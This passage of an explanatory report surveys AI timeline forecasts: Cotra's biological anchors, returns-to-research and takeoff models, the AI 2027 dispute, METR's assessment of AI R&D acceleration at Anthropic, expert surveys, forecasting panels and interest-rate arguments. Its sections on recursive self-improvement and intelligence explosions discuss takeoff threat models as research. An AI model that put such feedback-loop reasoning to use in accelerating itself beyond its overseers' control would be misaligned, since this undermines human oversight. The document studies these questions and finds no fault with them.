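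Two of them are based on computation that nature has already done. A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the *lifetime* anchor, which covers one person's learning up to age 32, is about 10²⁴ operations. The *evolution* anchor adds up the operations of every nervous system in the history of animal life and comes to about 10⁴¹.

Three more anchors assume an artificial neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and use results from machine learning to estimate how much training data it would need. They differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did, which is up to about a quarter of an hour in the first, up to about 12 days in the second, and up to decades in the third. Longer trials take more computation, so each step up multiplies the computation needed for training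 by roughly a thousand. The *genome* anchor also assumes very long trials, but a much smaller network, with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted. Cotra put 65 percent on the three neural-network anchors, 10 percent each on the evolution and genome anchors, and 5 percent on the lifetime anchor. The remaining 10 percent went to the possibility that none of these amounts of computing power would be enough.

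To get a date, she projected how much compute the richest developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years up to a ceiling. Under these assumptions, the effective compute that developers could afford grows about 2.5-fold a year.

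Suppose training transformative AI takes 10³¹ operations at 2025 efficiency, and the largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶. If the computing power of the largest run, adjusted for efficiency gains, grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach the requirement in about 11 years. If it grows roughly 12-fold a year, as researchers have measured for recent years, it will take about four. A requirement a thousand times higher would extend these times to about 18 and seven years. Misjudging the growth rate can therefore shift the date about as much as misjudging the requirement a thousandfold.

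In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. She did so partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to set off the transition, and that is easier than automating every kind of work.

The main criticism is that the brain may be irrelevant to how much computing power AI needs. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that Moravec had compared computers with the brain in the 1980s and predicted human-level AI by about 2010. This criticism seems hard to answer for the lifetime and evolution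 figures, which estimate how much computation nature used rather than how much an engineer would need. The neural-network anchors at least take their data requirements from real training runs, though they still take the size of the network from biology.

Cotra's growth assumptions have proved less accurate than her anchors. Based on Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, language-model algorithms improved three or four times as fast as she assumed. The raw lifetime figure was also too low, since training runs passed 10²⁴ operations years ago without producing transformative AI.

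### Returns to research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a fixed rate, no matter who does the research. Economists who study growth treat new ideas as the product of research effort, usually with diminishing returns. Charles Jones built a standard model of this kind in 1995, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested for diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that keeping Moore's law going had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also estimated that research productivity across the American economy had been halving about every 13 years.

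Companies have kept progress steady by hiring more people. AI could change this because better software would also supply more researchers. If an AI researcher needs half as much computing power as before, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forecasters summarise this in one number, the *returns to research* or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

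Suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips never changes. Doubling efficiency once requires cumulative research input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling there are also twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time for the next doubling:

next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

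If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |

When r is 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder problems, and efficiency grows exponentially. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though humans aren't holding it up. When r is 2, any number of doublings would fit into 41 months. Real software would run into some limit first, so r can't stay at 2 forever. A *software-only singularity* is a period in which r stays above 1 long enough for AI to improve enormously without new chips.

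Attempts to measure r have not settled whether it is above or below 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records of what they tried. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, with wide error ranges. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research as a whole. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last if r is 0.4 and 0.6 times as long if r is 3.6, so the full range doesn't rule out either a stall or an explosion.

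### Bottlenecks

The table assumes that AI does *all* the research. If people still do some of it, their share limits the speed-up, as in drug development. Even if AI does its share instantly, the speed-up is at most tenfold when AI does 90 percent of the work and a hundredfold when it does 99 percent. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. If AI does its 90 percent ten times faster rather than instantly, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3.

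Even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress in a year, and people may find ways around a slow step once it is the only thing delaying them. For example, a research team that can easily run a thousand small experiments might stop relying on the large one it used to wait for.

Forecasters argue about chips more than any other bottleneck, because if large experiments set the pace of research, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence in a decade of data on staff and computing power at four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, researchers could easily make up for missing compute. In another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers were almost useless without extra compute. The data were too limited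 to show which version was right.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson combined these ingredients in his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy. His simulation starts with companies spending more each year on chips, algorithms and training. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Some of those tasks are in chip design and AI research, so AI adds to the workforce improving the next system. The simulation also allows for bottlenecks, where the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest.

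Takeoff speed depends most on the gap between the effective compute needed for AI to do 20 percent of these tasks and the amount needed for all of them. Davidson's central guess was a factor of about 10,000. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, crossing that gap takes 3.7 years. If AI's own research made this growth twice as fast throughout, it would take less than two.

Allowing for uncertainty about all the inputs, Davidson gave a 50 percent chance that crossing the gap would take less than three years, a 25 percent chance of less than one year, and a 10 percent chance of less than three months. Nobody has found a good way to measure the gap. To estimate it, he drew on comparisons with animal brains, the unevenness of AI abilities and how performance improves with scale, but each is consistent with a gap many times wider or narrower.

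### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, relied on METR's time horizon instead of comparisons with the brain. It assigned substantial probability to a *superexponential* trend, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal objected that this curve reaches infinity on a date that hardly depends on what AI can do today.

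If each doubling of an AI's time horizon takes 90 percent as long as the one before, the forecast barely changes with the AI's current horizon, which is the evidence the model was supposed to use. Infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. Suppose the first takes 4.5 months and the target is a horizon of 1,000 hours. An AI that starts at one hour gets there in about 29 months, and one that starts at one second needs only 11 months more. With a constant doubling time, the weaker AI would need an extra four and a half years.

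titotal also found that the curve fitted the historical data badly and that the computer code did not match the written description in places. Lifland, one of the forecasters, conceded several of the errors, corrected the model and moved its dates somewhat later. He defended the accelerating curve, though, on the grounds that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so at some point the trend has to bend upward. That is a fair reason to include such a curve among the possibilities. It doesn't tell anyone when the bend begins, and the 10 percent was a guess.

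### The AI Futures Model and its changes in 2026

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model* around the end of 2025. The new model still uses time horizons at first, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. It then simulates how automated coding, and later automated judgement about which experiments to run, would speed up research. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that faster horizon growth and the strength of new coding models had moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

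By August they wanted a measure with a clearer endpoint, so they chose *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers at the leading companies work because of AI. They also added a method based on AI companies' revenue. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate only the part above 1. Lifland and colleagues published a version with three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

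Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |

The low figure, 1.04, is the bottom of the range METR found in an experiment with programmers. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high figure is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff.

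Few outsiders accept the survey figure at face value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the figure would mean Anthropic valued all its AI assistance as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it. The essay calls a speed-up of that size very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times what it had been in 2021 to 2024. Every standard economic model he tried gave a more than twofold gain in a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when an AI can produce lines almost for free. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

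Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is less impressive because the same three people chose all the thresholds. Their overall forecasts were still far apart. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070. They also made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model by requiring a new training run before a software improvement could take effect.

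### METR's study inside Anthropic

Every model of this kind needs an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and until November 2026 outsiders had only surveys and company statements as evidence. For METR's 11-week study at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, the company gave METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, records of code and AI use, and internal forecasts. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 people, but they could not try the unreleased models.

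METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate, which has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and the team was not unanimous.

The main evidence outsiders can examine is the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the test tasks' difficulty gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the speed-up was 1.4-fold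 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but there was no consensus among the staff. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. METR gave this very little weight, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. The 80 percent estimate is therefore much less certain than the finding that progress sped up.

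AI was still mostly assisting people. Researchers told METR that they could now try many ideas that would once have taken a day or two each to set up. They described early signs that AI might soon do important parts of model training alone. METR did not expect a shortage of ideas, computing power or data to stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

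Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the removals in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would have shown competitors how to go faster too. His reason is plausible, but the removals leave the best evidence on one of the field's central questions with a company that was about to sell its shares to the public.

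METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company gave it free use of its models. One team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further in a comment that Zvi quotes, saying that from her reading of the report, Anthropic had already passed the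 "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

### The forecasts of 10 November

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates five days after the study came out. Lifland and colleagues converted METR's twofold speed-up and 80 percent share into a 1.7-fold speed-up to isolate AI's contribution. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same number, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

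Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Suppose that effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, 4.4-fold from bigger training runs and 2.8-fold from better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.7 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If research output also depends equally on labour and computing power, so that quadrupling labour alone only doubles output, this takes about seven times as much labour. The equal split is only an illustration, but any similar split would require much more than a 1.7-fold increase in labour.

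The AI Futures Model had not seen this coming. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters responded by trying several simpler methods and by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. These are the dates they got for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
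| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Their overall forecast of 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they wrote the update partly to argue for a slowdown, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

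The agreement in the table comes largely from shared data. Nearly every method relies on METR's estimate, reports from Anthropic's employees or figures that Anthropic compiled about itself. The earliest date comes from a model that was badly wrong just recently, and filtering it keeps only the rare histories in which research automation was already advancing very fast. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the filtered model gave later dates.

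Sceptics have mostly disputed the input. If Ord's lower estimate of about 1.4 is right and AI caused 80 percent of that speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.3. According to Zvi, that was the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year, so there would have been little reason for anyone to change their forecast dates. Imas and Garicano's argument about spending would reduce the figure further. METR lists reasons it may have overestimated the change, such as the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check, and reasons it may have underestimated it, such as signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

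### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company can double its pace without being in a loop that keeps accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this difference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR on a paper that models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could sustain itself. A small extension of the model with fixed chips shows what this depends on.

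In that model, doubling software efficiency also doubled research input. It adds less if people still do part of the work or if experiments have to wait for chips. Suppose each doubling of efficiency multiplies research input by 2^φ, where φ is 1 for full automation without bottlenecks and 0 if AI is no help at all. Then

next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(1/r − φ)

and progress accelerates by itself only if r × φ is greater than 1. With r at 1.2 and φ at 1, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. If research depends equally on labour and a fixed supply of chips, φ is at most 0.5, and each doubling takes 26 percent longer. The same returns to research lead to an explosion in one case and a slowdown in the other.

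In reality, chips and staff are not fixed. If they grow at a steady rate and r × φ is below 1, software progress settles at a constant pace, 1/(1 − rφ) times what it would have been without AI's help. If r × φ is 0.5, for example, progress accelerates to twice that pace and stays there. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up fits both a loop with half the strength needed for runaway acceleration and a much stronger loop that had only just started.

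The two cases diverge later. If φ stays constant, the pace should level off over the next few generations of models. If AI takes over more of the research, φ rises, and the pace should keep increasing until something else limits it. METR found no bottleneck, which is evidence for continued acceleration, but the details are among those Anthropic removed. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis.

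The values of r and φ may matter less for when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives than the debate over them suggests. Lifland and colleagues get a date before the end of 2027 even if progress never exceeds its recent pace, provided they have estimated that pace correctly. What happens afterwards depends much more on r and φ. In Davidson's simple model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop.

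## Estimates from surveys, forecasting panels and markets

Even the AI Futures Model depends on its makers' judgement, for example about how much coding uplift would amount to an Automated Coder. Researchers can also ask people directly when a milestone will arrive. They can survey a large group once to record what its members believe at the time, or question the same panel repeatedly to see who has changed their mind. Forecasting platforms keep a question open, sometimes for years, and score the answers when the outcome becomes clear. Bond and share prices also depend on what investors expect, although no investor has to name a date.

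### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which went to authors from two machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the third, for which AI Impacts invited authors from six venues.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, with the notice *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

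The last two columns give the year by which the combined answers put the chance at 50 percent.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The obvious explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third surveys, though the wider choice of venues makes the comparison slightly uneven. The 2042 figure was more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published it, so it isn't a guide to what researchers think at the end of 2026.

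If 10 percent of the people invited respond and half of them expect HLMI by 2042, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent if nothing is known about the rest. The real uncertainty is much smaller, because a low response rate skews the results only if people's views affect whether they reply. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which summarised the third survey, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the invitation. AI Impacts had checked the groups it could identify, and the journal version of the 2023 paper reports that most of them responded at similar rates, but that check can't detect a difference in opinion within a group. According to Portfolio, the survey team also thinks the 2024 sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

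Each survey reached mostly different people, so a change in the median doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a separate survey in 2019 that included some of the 2016 respondents. The combined HLMI forecast of these repeat respondents moved from 2062 to 2076, while researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060.

### How the question shapes the answer

Full automation of labor should logically come no later than HLMI, but the 2024 respondents put it 56 years later. Different respondents answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, but both groups came from the same pool of researchers. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

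Both questions ask when machines *could* do the work, whether or not anyone uses them, and both tell respondents to ignore jobs where being human matters in itself, such as serving on a jury. The HLMI question also asks them to assume that science continues without major disruption. But before the question about full automation, respondents consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one that they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first probably leads them to give a later date. The word "task" may also bring to mind things computers already do, while "occupation" suggests a person's whole working life.

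*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Some respondents get fixed probabilities and give the years when they expect the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Others get fixed years, for example 10, 20 and 40 years from now, and give the probabilities. People who get fixed years tend to imply later dates, although someone with a settled distribution in mind would give equivalent answers to both forms. This suggests that neither form simply records an opinion the respondent already held. AI Impacts uses both and pools the answers.

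### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives only three points, and AI Impacts has to turn them into a full distribution. It fits a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves with one number for shape and one for scale, choosing the curve that passes closest to the three points. In the simplest member of the family, the chance that the event has happened within t years is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/s)

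where s is the scale. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 5 percent chance within 10 years, 11 percent within 20 and 20 percent within 40. A scale of 179 years fits these answers almost perfectly, and the curve reaches 50 percent after 124 years. The respondent said nothing about any date more than 40 years away, so that median comes from the shape of the curve.

AI Impacts then averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The published date is the year in which this mean reaches 50 percent. In 2023 it combined 1,714 answers about HLMI this way. A gamma curve always approaches 100 percent, so the method cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

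A reanalysis of the 2023 data, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines how much such choices affect the result. It pools the questions about tasks and occupations and recommends reporting two points instead of a median, a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This is a much better summary than "2047" because it shows that the researchers, taken together, don't know the date to within half a century.

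### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Every month it puts a set of questions to AI scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers, about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the American public. Participants explain their answers, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations from the early rounds.

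In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The main definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. A footnote in the same post instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

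Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

"AGI by 2050" therefore leaves out the condition. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The unconditional chance would reach 50 percent when the conditional chance reached 62.5 percent, around 2058 by linear interpolation between the published points.

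LEAP's definition is demanding, but that doesn't explain why its date is later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, so it should be harder to reach. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that a majority recognise it, which might add a few years. The rest of the difference probably comes from who answered and how the question was asked.

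In another LEAP question, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35 percent. Those levels are close to the usual definition of transformative AI, but the 35 percent is well above the 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 that follows from the experts' other answers. Some panellists may think AI could transform the world without meeting the AGI definition. The 35 percent is also a mean, which a few very confident people can raise, whereas the AGI figures are medians.

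LEAP is more informative about how forecasters changed their minds, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals moved by less than one level, and 11 percent lowered their forecast by more than one level.

Asking what the panel will agree on lets the institute settle vague questions, but it can confuse readers. In an earlier round, experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would judge AI in 2030 to be closest to a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute at first reported this as a 23 percent probability of that scenario, then corrected it. The two are different because an expert could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23 percent of the panel to disagree.

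### Metaculus and its criteria

Metaculus instead replaces the vague milestone with a list of tests. Anyone can enter a probability distribution and revise it whenever they like. The site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and awards points for accuracy when a question closes.

The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. A harder question requires passing a tougher Turing test, scoring highly on general-knowledge and programming benchmarks, and assembling a complicated model car. The median forecasts have been in the late 2020s for the first question and the early 2030s for the second.

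These dates are earlier than those from LEAP or AI Impacts mainly because the tests require much less. A system could meet every criterion on the easier list without being able to do any job. People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus may also expect faster progress than other people do, which could explain part of the gap.

Precise criteria can also delay the date a question resolves for trivial reasons. Someone has to show that one system meets all of them, and a company with a very capable model has little reason to test it on an old video game. Forecasters on this question are therefore partly predicting whether anyone will run the tests.

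Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the further problem that their prices can understate the probability of distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 14 years if an event happens, and everyone agrees that the event has a 90 percent chance. If traders could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, they would pay only about 52 cents for the contract. Someone who read that price as a probability would put the chance at 52 percent instead of 90.

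### What interest rates would show

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 to read AI timelines from a much larger market. Their paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* looks at *real* rates, meaning what lenders earn above inflation. The argument has four premises:

1. People like to spread their spending over time. Those who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now.
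2. People who expect humanity to be extinct in ten years also have less reason to save.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. Investors have enough at stake to act on what they expect, so if either outcome were likely soon, long-term real rates would already be high.

If long-term real rates are not high, it follows that investors don't expect either outcome soon. The first three premises come from a standard formula:

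r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, θ is how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3 percent when consumption grows 2 percent a year and 31 percent when it grows 30 percent a year.

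Investors don't know which future they are in, and this weakens the signal considerably. Take a bond that pays $1 in 30 years. At 3 percent throughout, it is worth 41 cents today. If growth jumps to 30 percent after ten years, everyone will be so rich by the end that the dollar is worth only about 0.15 cents to them now. With some chance of each future, the price is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

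| Chance that growth jumps in ten years | Price today | Yearly real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41 cents | 3.0% |
| 10% | 37 cents | 3.3% |
| 50% | 20 cents | 5.3% |
| 90% | 4 cents | 10.6% |

The same chances of extinction within the 30 years would give almost the same prices, since a bond is worth nothing if nobody is left to collect. A 10 percent chance of either outcome raises the yield by only a third of a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from other influences on interest rates. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI nearly certain, but only weak evidence that they have ruled it out.

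In 2025 the United States could borrow for 30 years at about 2.5 percent above inflation. The rate had been below zero in 2021, but most of the rise came before ChatGPT's release, while central banks were fighting inflation. Public debate in 2026 was about far smaller effects than those in the table. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, from the investor's newsletter Klement on Investing, mentions that some Federal Reserve officials have cited AI's productivity gains as a reason for *lower* interest rates. It argues against this view with a forecast that AI will add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth over five years.

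Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today, and extinction would eliminate them. An AI company could also become very valuable without transforming the economy. A company expected to earn $50 billion a year might be worth $1 trillion, yet those earnings would be less than 0.05 percent of world output.

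Critics of the argument mostly attack the premises about saving and investors. A worker who expects AI to take their job has good reason to save more, and so does anyone who thinks only owners of capital will share in the growth. People might also save more if they expect AI to create things worth waiting for, such as treatments that greatly extend life. Each of these motives would hold interest rates down even if everyone expected transformative AI.

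The few investors who expect transformative AI may be unable to move the market. Betting on higher interest rates pays off only if other investors come to agree before transformative AI arrives, because the winnings are useless after extinction and matter much less in a world of sudden abundance. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who is right early could still make a large profit. They also found that, across countries, higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real interest rates. This supports the link between growth and interest rates but can't show that investors have thought properly about AI.

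### Whose judgement to use

AI researchers know the technology, superforecasters know how to handle probabilities, and economists know how slowly new technologies have affected output. Employees of AI companies see unreleased systems, but many own shares, and people who doubt that AI will be important are less likely to take such jobs. Each group has knowledge that makes its forecasts worth considering and a likely bias to correct for, but nobody knows how large the corrections should be.

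The groups disagree in predictable ways. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Karger et al. (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the economy under different scenarios. According to Klement on Investing, the typical forecast in every group except the AI specialists was for growth of no more than 4 percent a year, even if AI progresses rapidly. That is far below the 30 percent that growth models allow.

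Recent results favour the people closest to the technology. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But those forecasts were about what AI would be able to do within months, so economists could still be right that the effects on growth will lag.

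The definition of AGI can affect a survey's results more than the choice of group surveyed. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 percent thought it already existed and another 44 percent expected it within five years. The median LEAP expert, with a stricter definition, gave a date more than two decades away. The poll was small, but sampling error can't explain so large a gap.

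A group's estimate depends on how the individual answers are combined. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a poll from 2012 and 2013, the median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled up the mean, and no answer could be early enough to balance them.

Averaging probabilities has the opposite effect. Suppose five people put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 2, 5, 5, 40 and 90 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 28 percent. The median ignores how confident the last two are, which is sensible unless they have good grounds for their estimates. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 17 percent here.

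Combining forecasts into a single number also hides what kind of uncertainty they contain. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues report that when experts were asked about the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter said at least 81 percent and another quarter said at most 30 percent.

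### AI systems as forecasters

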